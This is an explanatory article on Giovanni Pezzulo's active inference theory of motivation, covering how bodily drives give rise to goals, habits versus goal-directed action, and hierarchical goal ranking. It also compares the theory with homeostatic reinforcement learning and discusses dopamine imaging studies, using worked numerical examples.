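# Giovanni Pezzulo's Active Inference Theory of Motivation and Goal-Directed Control

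## Motivation, goals and the basics of active inference

Active inference is a theory of the brain in which perception and action both serve to reduce the mismatch between what an organism's internal model predicts and what the organism senses. The theoretical neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory, and the 2022 textbook *Active Inference*, by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, was its first comprehensive treatment.

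Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist at the Italian National Research Council in Rome, has used active inference to explain motivation, chiefly in two papers with Friston and Francesco Rigoli. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) aims to show how goals arise from regulating the body. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2018) examines how the brain ranks competing goals and acts on them.

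Someone who gets hungry at noon still has to decide what to eat and how to get it, perhaps choosing between a canteen downstairs, a bakery across the road and dinner at home in the evening. Either decision can change separately. If the canteen is locked, the person may have to get food another way even though the same dish still sounds good. A decision to lose weight can change what the person wants even when all the same food is available. Yet the two decisions have to fit each other, since there is little use in wanting a dish that nobody nearby serves. In 2018 Pezzulo and colleagues called this a drive-to-goal problem. A drive is a motivation that comes directly from a bodily need, such as hunger or thirst. A goal is a represented future outcome that guides action, such as lunch at a particular table. Psychologists had long used both words, but Pezzulo and colleagues complained in 2015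 that the mechanism leading from drives to goals often remained unclear.

### Four kinds of behaviour

Animal-learning theory, the study of how animals come to link stimuli, actions and outcomes, separates four kinds of behaviour. A reflex is an innate response to a stimulus, such as a dog salivating when food is in its mouth. A Pavlovian response is an innate response to a learned signal. For example, the dog comes to salivate at a bell that has often rung before meals. A habit is a learned action that a familiar cue triggers. A driver who usually turns left at a crossroads to get to the office may do so even when going somewhere else. A goal-directed action depends on the outcome the agent expects from it, as when someone crosses town to eat at a good restaurant.

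Habits and goal-directed actions can look identical, so experimenters tell them apart by making the outcome less valuable. They train a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then let it eat until the pellets lose their appeal. A moderately trained rat stops pressing, but an extensively trained one continues. An action counts as goal-directed only if it responds to changes in the outcome's value or in the link between the action and the outcome.

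Standard accounts give each kind of behavior its own mechanism. Reflexes rest on fixed wiring, and Pavlovian responses on learned associations between two stimuli. For habits, the usual proposal is a store of "cached" values, one for each action in each situation, built up by past reinforcement. Looking up a cached value takes very little computation, but the value changes only with extensive relearning. Goal-directed action needs a model of what each action would bring about and a search through the possibilities, which is flexible but takes much more computation. *Modeling motor control in continuous-time Active Inference* (Priorelli, Maggiore and colleagues, 2023) finds the same division in mainstream theories of movement, between rigid mechanisms that need little computation and flexible ones that need a lot. These accounts must also explain which mechanism controls the body at a given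 moment, and an influential proposal gives control to whichever is less uncertain. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston replaced this arrangement with a single computation at different levels of one hierarchy.

### Prediction errors and the two ways to remove them

That computation starts from a generative model, a statistical description of how hidden states produce observations. A hidden state is anything the organism cannot observe directly and has to infer. For example, an apple and body temperature are hidden states, while the apple's image on the retina and the firing of temperature receptors are the corresponding observations. Observations come through exteroceptive signals about the outside world, proprioceptive signals about the muscles and joints, and interoceptive signals about the inside of the body.

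The model has two parts. The prior gives the probability of each hidden state before any data arrive, and the likelihood gives the probability of each observation given each hidden state. Running the model forwards yields predictions, while running it backwards, from observation to probable cause, yields a revised probability distribution over the hidden states, which the literature calls a belief. Beliefs in this sense need not be conscious, and the spinal cord can take part in them.

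A prediction error is the difference between a predicted and an actual sensation. Its influence depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which measures how much confidence a signal or a belief deserves. For example, a reading from a good thermometer should change one's estimate of the temperature far more than a guess from the look of the sky, because the reading is more precise.

An organism can remove a prediction error by revising the prediction until it fits the sensation, which is perception, or by acting until the sensation fits the prediction. Raising a finger is an example of the second. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2013), in *Predictions not commands*, proposed that the motor areas of the brain send predictions of how the finger will feel once it is up, whereas in the conventional view they send commands to the muscles. The finger is still down, so there is a proprioceptive error,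 and reflex arcs in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the error is gone.

Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, simulated the simplest version, a "finger" whose posture is a single angle. In one run the finger was fixed at vertical, but the model initially inferred that it was horizontal. Over about 100 steps, the model corrected the inferred angle to vertical. In another run the inferred angle was correct at the start, but the model had a prior that favoured horizontal. The prior pulled the inferred angle away from vertical, and the finger moved to close the resulting gap between the inferred and felt angles. After about 100 steps the real, inferred and preferred angles coincided.

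A further run kept the prior and took away the action, and it makes the role of precision easy to see. The inferred angle settled at a compromise:

inferred angle = (Πs × felt angle + Πp × preferred angle) / (Πs + Πp)

Here Πs is the precision of the proprioceptive signal and Πp the precision of the prior. If the felt angle is 90 degrees, the preferred angle is 0 and the precisions are equal, as in the simulation, the inferred angle is 45 degrees. If the prior were ten times as precise as the signal, the inferred angle would be about 8 degrees, even though the finger would still be at 90. A system with a very precise prior hardly revises it, as Priorelli and colleagues explain, so it can remove the error only by moving.

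Some priors have to be stubborn in this way. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, in *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and Active Inference*, imagine a thirsty animal under a hot sun that "changes its mind" and starts to predict sunburn and dehydration. Its predictions would be accurate, but it would soon die. The animal does better with a fixed prediction that its body temperature will be about 37 degrees. The heat conflicts with this prediction, so the animal moves into the shade. Such a prior acts as a set point, the value at which a control system tries to hold a variable, as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. Physiologists call correcting a departure from a set point homeostasis, and acting in advance to prevent one allostasis.

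The idea that people select actions by their expected effects is older than active inference, and psychologists call it ideomotor theory. Priorelli and colleagues describe one experiment that supports it. People pressed one of four buttons arranged in a row according to a colour on a screen, and each press made a second stimulus appear in one of four places. They pressed faster when the place matched the button's position, even though the second stimulus appeared only after the press.

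### Scoring beliefs and scoring plans

Both ways of removing an error lower a single quantity, variational free energy:

F = D( Q(x) ‖ P(x) ) − E[ ln P(y | x) ]

Here x is the hidden states and y is the observations. Q(x) is the current belief about the hidden states, P(x) is the prior, and P(y | x) is the likelihood. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. E is an average, here over Q(x), and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is complexity, or how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second is accuracy, or how well the belief explains the observations. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so a good belief explains the observations while staying as close to the prior as it can. For example, if the canteen is dark at noon, a power cut and the company having stopped serving lunch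 explain the darkness equally well, but believing in a power cut requires a much smaller change from the prior.

The same quantity can be rearranged:

F = D( Q(x) ‖ P(x | y) ) − ln P(y)

P(x | y) is the exact answer that Bayes' rule would give, and −ln P(y) is the surprise of the observations, which is large when the model gives them a low probability. Since a divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. Perception reduces the divergence by improving the belief, while action reduces the surprise by changing the observations. In simple cases like the finger, F reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision.

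Variational free energy concerns data that have already arrived, which is no help to someone deciding where to have lunch. To compare policies, meaning sequences of actions considered as plans, the theory uses expected free energy, which averages over the observations that each policy would probably bring:

G(π) = − E[ ln P(y | C) ] − E[ D( Q(x | y, π) ‖ Q(x | π) ) ]

Here π is a policy, and both averages run over the observations that the model predicts under it. C stands for the organism's preferences, and P(y | C) is the probability of an observation under those preferences. The first average is the pragmatic value of the policy, which is high when the predicted outcomes are the preferred ones. In the second average, Q(x | π) is the belief about hidden states that the organism would hold under the policy before seeing the result, and Q(x | y, π) is the belief after seeing it. The average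 distance between these beliefs is the expected information gain, or epistemic value. Both averages enter with a minus sign, so better policies have lower G. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of a simulated rodent in a maze where several spots look alike. Routes through a spot that looks like no other have higher epistemic value, because the animal can find out where it is there.

In an invented example of this trade-off, the hungry person's model gives a prior probability of 0.9 to having eaten by two o'clock and 0.1 to not having eaten. The canteen has food left four days in five, purely by chance, and the bakery yields lunch with a probability of one half. The pragmatic term then gives the canteen a G of 0.54 and the bakery a G of 1.20. A regular knows that the bakery sells out at random and learns nothing from going there, so the scores don't change. For a newcomer, the one half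 expresses ignorance about whether the bakery serves lunch at all. Going there would settle this, and the information gain of 0.69 lowers the bakery's G to 0.51, slightly better than the canteen's.

Curiosity has a limited influence on the choice of policy. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so information counts towards a choice only if the policy's consequences are otherwise desirable, as Pezzulo and colleagues pointed out in 2018. An outcome with a prior probability of one in a million adds almost 14 to G if it is certain to follow, whereas the answer to a single yes-or-no question can lower G by at most 0.69.

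A softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities:

P(π) = exp( −γ G(π) ) / Σ exp( −γ G(π′) )

P(π) is the probability of selecting policy π, exp is the exponential function, and the sum Σ runs over all available policies π′, so that the probabilities add up to one. The factor γ is the precision of beliefs about policies, or confidence in the plan. The regular chooses the canteen 66 per cent of the time when γ is 1 and 93 per cent of the time when γ is 4. The newcomer, whose two scores are nearly equal, chooses each option about half the time when γ is 1. Many models of choice contain a parameter like γ, which researchers tune to fit behaviour. In active inference, according to Pezzulo and colleagues in 2015, the same free energy minimisation that produces the beliefs also determines the optimal γ. The 2018 theory also assigns a precision to preferences. A motivational hierarchy sets this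 precision for the control hierarchy, which works out the plans.

### Prior preferences in place of rewards

In this theory, a goal is an outcome with high prior probability. This probability is called a prior preference, and its logarithm serves as the outcome's incentive value. In the lunch example, the difference in incentive value between eating and not eating is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2.

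Active inference represents preferences as probabilities. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, start from the remark that a fish cannot live out of water. Anyone who knew only that something was a living fish would strongly expect to find it in water, and in that sense a fish on dry land is in an improbable state for a fish. Prior preferences are probabilities of this sort, as distinct from forecasts of what will happen. A hungry passenger on a stalled train may be quite sure that there will be no lunch today, and the model can represent both the preference and the forecast. P(y | C) still makes lunch probable, while the observations predicted under every available policy do not include it. The pragmatic term in G measures how poorly the predicted observations fit the preferences.

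In reinforcement learning, the main rival framework in both psychology and machine learning, an agent receives a separate signal, the reward, and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. It typically learns a value function, which estimates how much future reward to expect from each state, and corrects this estimate using the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. In active inference, the prior over outcomes takes the place of a separate reward signal. Preferences under this prior and information gain are both expressed in log probabilities, so the value of eating and the value of exploring can be compared on the same scale.

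A value function scores a state of the world, whereas expected free energy scores a policy in light of the agent's beliefs. The regular and the newcomer stand on the same street corner with the same appetite, two options and chances of lunch, but they score the bakery differently because they know different things about it. Another difference is that prediction errors drive movement in active inference, such as the movement of the finger. In most reinforcement-learning schemes, a stimulus triggers the response and the error only adjusts what the agent learns from it.

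The vocabulary of active inference can mislead readers from psychology. Papers in the field use "priors", and often simply "beliefs", for what researchers in animal learning call drives and goals.

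## How bodily needs give rise to goals

In the 2015 account by Pezzulo and colleagues, a drive begins as a prediction about the body. Overheating, for example, produces an interoceptive prediction error. An autonomic reflex removes the error, much as a spinal reflex does when it moves a finger, but it acts on glands and smooth muscle. The animal sweats until the sensed temperature matches the predicted one. Higher parts of the brain can change this set point by sending down a different prediction.

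### Errors that the animal can fix now

An animal can cool itself by sweating, but no reflex inside the body can supply food, so a hungry animal has to go and find some. Two obstacles make it hard for the nervous system to turn a need for glucose into the right movements. First, interoceptive and proprioceptive pathways do not connect directly at the lower levels of the nervous system, only higher up, in areas that combine several senses. An error about glucose therefore cannot contract a muscle in the way that an error about a finger's position can. Second, glucose rises minutes or even hours after a meal, and by then the animal has done many other things that might have caused the rise. Working out which action caused it is known as the credit assignment problem.

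Pezzulo and colleagues proposed that animals get around both obstacles by learning a generative model that covers the body and the outside world together. In their example, the model treats a burger as a single hidden cause that predicts a certain sight and taste, a grasping movement and, later, more glucose in the blood. When a hungry animal predicts that it is eating, the prediction conflicts with the sensation of an empty mouth. The muscles can remove that error within seconds, and doing so removes the glucose error later. The animal thus regulates its glucose by controlling eating, using an error it can fix now as a proxy for one it can't.

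The same model lets animals act early. They usually eat well before their blood sugar becomes dangerously low, and a person who expects a tiring afternoon can prepare food in the morning. Through conditioning, learned signals can also trigger the early release of insulin and ghrelin, two hormones involved in metabolism, so that the body prepares for a meal before it arrives. On this view, hunger includes both a reading of low glucose and the belief that acting in a certain way will prevent low glucose.

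### One hierarchy for four kinds of behaviour

Pezzulo and colleagues then added layers to this model, one for each kind of behaviour in animal-learning theory. The first layer produces innate responses. Food on the tongue causes a taste that the model did not predict, and the error travels upwards. The model revises its beliefs and predicts the sensations that normally go with eating, including those of a mouth producing saliva. The salivary glands fulfil this prediction by producing saliva. The learned or innate link connects one expected sensation to the next, whereas a conventional account links the taste directly to the response. In this model, the response occurs only at the lowest level, where a reflex removes an error.

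For a Pavlovian response, the sequence of events the animal expects must include an outside event. When a bell rings, the dog's model predicts food and the bodily sensations that accompany it, and the dog salivates. For an instrumental response, the sequence must also include the animal's own movement. Suppose the bell rings whenever the animal moves its hand. The model then links the feeling of the movement to the sound and the food. When it predicts the whole sequence, it also predicts how the movement will feel, and the spinal reflexes carry out the movement.

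Goal-directed choice also takes context and the future into account. A restaurant sign, for example, indicates which of several learned sequences is appropriate, and the top level selects that sequence by adjusting the precision of the prediction errors in the level below. The top level also represents future states, and it compares a preferred one, such as having had dinner, with the outcomes it predicts from the present situation.

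Each layer works through the ones beneath it, so even an elaborate plan for dinner is carried out through reflex arcs. Pezzulo and colleagues suggested that the hierarchy evolved in roughly this order, extending older control loops rather than replacing them. They presented the layers as diagrams, and the paper's one simulation, of an animal using a cue to find the reward in a T-shaped maze, did not test the link from glucose to eating.

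### Why overtrained rats keep pressing

In devaluation experiments, overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food even when they are full. This behavior, which Pezzulo and colleagues took from a 1998 paper by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson, is an obvious challenge for a single hierarchy. The standard explanation is that a habit system takes over, and its cached value for pressing does not change when the rat is full.

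The 2015 account uses a single system with higher and lower levels. During overtraining, prediction errors at the lower level about the lever, the press and the pellets become very precise. Higher levels may still correctly represent that the pellets are not worth having, but they can no longer reduce the precision of those errors. Seeing the lever therefore produces a prediction of how pressing will feel, and reflexes fulfil that prediction by producing the press.

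Pezzulo and colleagues also explained why learning makes an animal this rigid. If pressing has always been rewarded, a model that ignores context is just as accurate as one that includes it, and less complex. Minimising free energy therefore favours removing the parameters through which context influenced the action. This harms the rat only when the usual cues mislead it, as experimenters arrange in a devaluation test.

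If the higher levels have only lost influence, attention should restore it at once, because in this theory attention raises the precision of higher-level beliefs. But if the parameters are gone, the rat would have to relearn them. The driver who prepares to turn left out of habit, then remembers that today's destination is not the office and turns right, is an example of the first case. The higher levels quickly regain influence, and the driver doesn't have to relearn the town.

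Pezzulo's explanation is harder to separate from the standard two-system one. Both can explain why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever and why people fall back on habits when a second task demands their attention. Evidence that habit and planning jointly shape behaviour fits a continuum between the two, but Pezzulo and colleagues conceded that two systems working in parallel could produce the same behaviour. The leading two-system model also gives control to whichever system is less uncertain, which is close to deciding by precision.

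Damage to the lower levels is more informative. Higher levels act only through lower ones, so a rat that loses the level underlying its lever-pressing habit should also lose goal-directed pressing. If the habitual and goal-directed systems are separate, the goal-directed one should survive, and the rat should go back to pressing only for food it wants. Another test would use the precisions. The theory does not tune them to behaviour, so researchers who know a rat's training history should be able to predict before the devaluation test whether it will keep pressing.

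### Goals without a present need

A goal can also become independent of the drive that gave rise to it. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of going to a fancy restaurant. This goal is clearly related to hunger or the wish for company, but a person can pursue it without being hungry, and arriving at the restaurant does not itself raise blood glucose.

They describe such goals as conditionally independent of drives. In statistics, two variables are conditionally independent if, once a third variable is known, neither gives any further information about the other. For the restaurant this means:

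P(search | goal, hunger) = P(search | goal)

Hunger can affect whether the person adopts the goal, but once they have, the search proceeds in the same way whether or not they are hungry.

A goal's origin can therefore differ from its present cause. Someone may have come to like restaurants because meals there ended hunger, but look for one tonight because a friend sent a message. This account goes beyond the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated motivation research in the 1940s and 1950s and held that outcomes reinforce behaviour by reducing a drive. Pezzulo and colleagues also cite Richard Passingham and Steven Wise, who argue that the newer prefrontal areas of monkeys, apes and humans made learning more flexible, for example by letting an animal form a foraging goal after a single experience. This flexibility also means that a person can go on pursuing a goal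 such as gambling when it does harm.

Overtrained rats also press a lever for food when they are not hungry, so acting without hunger does not prove that an animal has an independent goal. A person whose goal is independent of hunger still acts according to the expected outcome, whereas the overtrained rat presses regardless of it. For example, the person will try another restaurant if the first is closed, and may give up the idea of going on hearing that the cook has left.

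In their 2015 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues say that drives constrain which goals an animal acquires, but they don't specify how independent a goal becomes of the need that gave rise to it. They give no equation for how a new goal gets its prior probability or how much of that probability remains when the original need has gone.

### Simulated bodies, with and without reward

Tschantz, Barca, Maisto and colleagues, including Pezzulo and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, simulated part of the theory in *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using Active Inference* (2022). They studied interoceptive control, the regulation of bodily variables such as temperature, thirst and hunger, and some of the ways it goes wrong. Every form of control reduced the discrepancy between expected and actual interoceptive sensations, but homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed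 control each used a different kind of generative model.

This result makes the 2015 claim of a single computation more precise. Agents minimise the same quantity throughout, but an agent whose model covers only the present cannot begin to plan just by minimising it further. Caria and Pezzulo (2026), in *Emotion and allostatic control*, describe a similar division in emotion regulation. Simple models are enough to reduce present errors, but choosing between policies requires a model with "temporal depth", which can predict the results of future actions.

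The simulations show that one principle can produce all three forms of control, but not that animals work this way. Tschantz and colleagues proposed using the models to derive detailed predictions about brain and body signals that experimenters could test. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, notes that such simulations take a lot of computation because the agent has to maintain and update a generative model, and that existing comparisons of homeostatic and allostatic control involve single agents without social interaction.

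A theory can also start from bodily set points and keep reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, represent the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. They give "drive" a numerical meaning, the distance of that point from the set point:

D(H) = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

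H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the current value of variable i, and h*ᵢ is its set point. The constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

As an invented example, suppose that n is 4, m is 2, and an animal is 10 units below its glucose set point. A meal that provides 4 units reduces its drive from 100 to 36, so the reward is 64. The same meal has a reward of 24 for an animal that is 5 units short and −16 for one already at its set point. A second need lowers the reward. If the first animal is also 10 units short of water, the reward of the meal falls from 64 to about 35. Experiments show both patterns. Food-deprived rats work harder for food, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

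A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns which actions bring this reward. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal discounts future rewards, the policy that collects the most discounted reward also minimises its discounted departures from the set point. The proof depends on discounting because, without it, every rise in drive cancels against a later fall, and a route that takes the animal close to starvation earns as much total reward as a safe route to the same final state.

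The scheme also explains anticipation, which Hull's theory could not. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same, since warming up early kept them closer to the set point overall.

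They also modelled an experiment that is directly relevant to the burger example. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key, although related experiments found that water relieves thirst equally well by either route. Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals use taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much an outcome will reduce drive, long before the body has absorbed it. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Pezzulo and colleagues likewise use the sensations of eating as a proxy for a later change in glucose, so the experiment supports an assumption that both theories share and doesn't favour either.

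The theories are also mathematically close. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the probability of finding an organism in a bodily state is proportional to exp(−D(H)). The set point is then the most probable state, and the drive D(H) equals surprise apart from an additive constant. The theories still disagree about the mechanism, since homeostatic reinforcement learning requires the brain to compute a reward and pass it to a learning system. A reward that consists only of drive reduction also does not explain curiosity, whereas expected free energy does.

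### The dark room

Pezzulo and colleagues used bodily needs to answer the "dark room" problem, the objection that organisms that act to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Exteroceptive errors stay small in such a room, but the occupant keeps using up glucose and water, so interoceptive errors grow. The body also changes constantly, which creates new set points and goals. Exteroceptive states can vary widely as long as interoceptive states stay within a safe range, which leaves room for exploration. *Flexible intentions* makes a related argument, illustrated earlier by the fish on dry land, that an organism's own model treats the states that suit its phenotype, or set of traits, as the least surprising, so a dark room is very surprising for a starving animal.

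This reply explains why a hungry animal leaves the dark room. It is less convincing for an animal that is fed, warm and rested and has food within reach, because that animal has no pressing bodily reason to leave. Epistemic value partly explains why it would leave anyway, since an unexplored place offers information and a familiar dark room offers almost none.

The theory still has to explain where the bodily priors come from. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* points out that variational free energy is only a mathematical measure of dissimilarity, so its biological content must have another source. Nothing in the equation for F favours a body temperature of 37 degrees over one of 20. An agent with a strong enough prior for sitting in the dark on an empty stomach would minimise free energy by staying there until it died. Adding a prior for being fed would make the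 agent leave, but it assumes the preference that the theory was supposed to explain.

The complaint is correct for innate needs, and Pezzulo and colleagues largely accept it, because they attribute the initial priors to evolution. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024), which simulates an agent with an artificial physiology in a changing environment, also allows for hard-wired preferences such as a set point for body temperature. Keramati and Gutkin also attribute their set points to evolution, and according to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, they referred to active inference to explain why there should be a desired bodily state at all.

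The complaint is stronger against learned goals. Pezzulo and colleagues trace these goals to bodily needs, but doing so explains something only if the needs limit which goals a person can acquire. Once goals can operate independently of drives, a theorist can explain why someone gambles away the rent by saying that the person's model gives gambling a high prior probability, and can explain any other behaviour the same way. To rule this out, researchers would have to estimate the prior from the person's learning history or from one set of choices, then use it to predict other choices.

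## How competing goals are ranked and pursued

Pezzulo and colleagues built their 2018 theory around the example of a diner who has finished the main course and has to decide whether to have dessert, and whether to take it from the trolley or ask a waiter. The diner already has several goals, and the theory concerns which one takes priority and how the diner then pursues it.

The answer depends on two kinds of context. The control context determines what each action will probably bring about. Helping oneself to a cake works at home but may be the wrong thing to do in a restaurant. The motivational context determines how desirable each outcome is. Pezzulo and colleagues divide both into three levels of increasing complexity:

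| Level | Control: how to get it | Motivation: how much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A cake within reach invites grasping | Low blood sugar makes a rich dessert attractive |
| General rule | In restaurants, waiters bring the food | A diet favours an apple |
| Particular occasion | On buffet day, guests serve themselves | A birthday excuses the cake |

Goals can conflict within a level, as when thirst competes with hunger, or between levels, as when keeping to a diet competes with eating cake at a birthday party. In both the control and motivational hierarchies, a higher level resolves the conflict by changing what the level below favours.

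Handling control and motivation separately saves a lot of computation. Suppose there are ten control contexts and ten motivational ones. Treating every combination as a new problem would give the brain a hundred problems to solve, but handling the two sets separately would give it twenty. This saving depends on the two being nearly independent. Their decisions still have to fit each other, however, so the two systems exchange messages. Pezzulo and colleagues list how the brain avoids chasing unattainable goals, or giving up on attainable ones too early, as an open question.

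### How a goal reaches the hand

Each level of the control hierarchy has its own states, policies and expectations about how one state leads to another. A state at one level, such as "dining in a restaurant", sets the starting state for the level below and the prior preferences over the states that should follow, such as reading the menu, calling the waiter and ordering. The lower level compares its policies by expected free energy and selects one. At the bottom, the preferred states become set points for muscles and glands, which reflexes then act to reach.

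Messages also travel upwards, carrying evidence of progress, so that the higher level can revise the plan if, say, no waiter appears. A single state at the higher level lasts through many changes below it, so the diner can keep dessert in mind while looking around the room.

Using the higher levels takes effort and time, so, as with habits, a simple model is better when it predicts well enough. For example, someone alone at home with a cake on the table hardly needs the higher levels.

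The motivational hierarchy infers how much each goal matters at the moment and sets the precision of the corresponding preferences. The more precise a preference is, the more it counts when the control hierarchy compares policies. Pezzulo and colleagues compare this to attention. Just as a person listening for a faint sound gives more weight to hearing, a hungry person gives more weight to taste and fullness when deciding what to do.

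### Cake, apple and three kinds of precision

The numbers in this example are invented. Each dessert has certain outcomes and the diner has nothing to learn from either, so only the preferences matter. Cake has a log preference of 2 for taste and 0 for keeping the diet, and the apple has 0 for taste and 2 for the diet. (These are relative values, because any constant added to both desserts cancels out.) Each dessert's score is

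score = ω(taste) × taste preference + ω(diet) × diet preference

where ω is the precision of each preference. The softmax rule then gives

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp( −γ [ score(cake) − score(apple) ] ))

with the policy precision γ set to 1.

| Context | ω(taste) | ω(diet) | Score of cake | Score of apple | P(cake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Dieting | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
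| Birthday | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The diner likes the taste of cake equally in all three rows. Only the weight of that preference changes, and that change reverses the choice.

Raising policy precision (γ) to 2 makes the diner more decisive without changing the ranking of the desserts. The probability of cake rises from 0.73 to 0.88 on the ordinary evening and falls from 0.12 to 0.02 during the diet. Sensory precision instead affects the diner's beliefs about the facts, such as how full they are.

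The first two are easy to confuse in the 2018 paper because Pezzulo and colleagues used γ there for the precision of the messages that set goals, although in 2015 they had used it for the precision of policies. They connected both with dopamine. When only one kind of outcome is at stake, the two have the same effect on choice. If two cakes differ only in taste, the choice between them depends on γ multiplied by ω(taste), so doubling either one gives the same result. Distinguishing them requires at least two kinds of outcome, or a choice that also involves information.

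Many people find a task hard to start but also hard to drop once they have made progress, even if the reward is small. Pezzulo and colleagues explain this as positive feedback, in which progress makes the goal look more achievable and so raises the precision of the policies that lead to it. But policy precision, γ, multiplies the score of every policy in the softmax rule. If the current plan scores 2 and a rival scores 3, a person with a γ of 1 stays with the current plan 27 per cent of the time, and a person with a γ of 4 only 2 per cent of the time. Higher policy precision therefore explains persistence only while the current plan is still the best one. Progress would also have to raise the precision of that particular goal to explain why people refuse a better offer.

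### Waiting for a better offer

The 2018 paper illustrates policy selection with a simulated "waiting game" of 16 trials. A player starts with a low offer, which may stay, turn into a high offer or disappear. The model has five hidden states: a low offer in play, a high offer in play, no offer, a low offer accepted and a high offer accepted. The player prefers the two accepted states, the high one more strongly, and must decide on each trial whether to accept or wait. In one run, the high offer came at the tenth choice and the player took it. In another, the low offer disappeared at the fifth choice. Policy precision rose in the first run and fell in the second.

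Pezzulo and colleagues suggest reading the game as a contest between the urge to grab food and the higher-level plan to call a waiter, but they acknowledge that the game is not explicitly hierarchical. The simulation has only one level, and the player's preferences never change.

Certain neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These neurons initially respond to a reward, but once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead. The usual explanation is that dopamine signals a reward prediction error. In the 2015 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues treated dopamine as policy precision and simulated an animal in a T-shaped maze where a cue showed which arm contained the reward. The simulated dopamine response moved from the reward to the cue because the cue made the animal confident about where to go. The simulation shows that policy precision can produce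 the same pattern, but it doesn't favour precision over reward prediction error, which was designed to explain that pattern.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, tried to separate the two explanations in people. They scanned 26 volunteers playing a version of the waiting game for real money and analysed data from 24. The first offer was between 9 and 35 pence, the high offer was always 80 pence, and each game lasted four or eight trials. Reward prediction errors are mainly a learning signal, so the players practised for an hour beforehand so that they would have nothing left to learn during the scan. This was meant to isolate dopamine's role in planning.

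Separating precision from value is difficult because the model ties them together:

γ = α / (1 − V)

Here α is a player's baseline precision and V is the expected value of the policies, which is at most zero. With α at 8, for example, precision is 2 when V is −3, 4 when V is −1 and 8 when V is 0. V includes both the expected amount of money and a bonus for keeping several outcomes open. The model explained 81 per cent of the variance in the players' choices with this bonus and 78 per cent without it.

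Estimated precision predicted activity in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, the two midbrain regions that contain most dopamine neurons. When Schwartenbeck and colleagues added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, precision still predicted activity in the ventral tegmental area but narrowly missed significance in the substantia nigra. Value and the current offer did not significantly predict activity in either region. This is reasonable evidence that the midbrain tracks something like confidence in a plan, although brain imaging cannot measure dopamine directly.

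Schwartenbeck and colleagues' findings are not evidence about the precision of goals, because nothing in their game made money matter more at some times than at others. Their model had a parameter, κ, that worked like a precision of goals. It scaled the differences between amounts of money before the model turned them into preferences. But they estimated κ once for each player and kept it constant throughout the game, and for 21 of the 24 players the estimate was within half a per cent of its starting value.

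### Goals set from above, and needs that change them

Van de Maele, Dhoedt, Pezzulo and colleagues (2023) tested the control hierarchy more directly in *Bridging Cognitive Maps*. They simulated a rat in a maze with three corridors, where the reward appears only if the rat visits the corridors in the order left, centre, right, centre. The correct move from a side corridor is always back to the centre, but to choose correctly from the centre, the rat has to remember which side it came from.

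The model has two levels. The lower level represents the hippocampus and contains a map of the maze. The higher level represents the medial prefrontal cortex and contains a map of the stages of the task. The higher level selects a corridor, which becomes the preferred state of the lower level. When the simulated rat arrives, the lower level sends the rat's location to the higher level. The rat was almost perfect on the easy moves and made over 80 per cent of the hard ones correctly. When the researchers stopped the higher level from carrying its beliefs forward from one stage to the next, accuracy fell to chance on the hard moves but did not decline on the easy ones. Real rats had shown the same pattern when experimenters disrupted bursts of hippocampal activity at the decision points.

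The model matches the rats less closely in a version with three alternating rules. The disrupted model made the same types of error as rats with a disrupted prefrontal cortex, but it went back and forth between two corridors 38 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in the rats. Van de Maele and colleagues also predict that cutting off all upward messages would make an animal keep returning to one corridor, which nobody had yet tested. Their results support the idea that a higher level can steer a lower one by setting its goals. They aren't evidence about motivation, because the simulated rat has a fixed preference for the reward. Rangarajan and Rao's *Hierarchical Active Inference Using Successor Representations* (2026) presents another hierarchical model, which is also about planning and is meant to make active inference work on larger problems.

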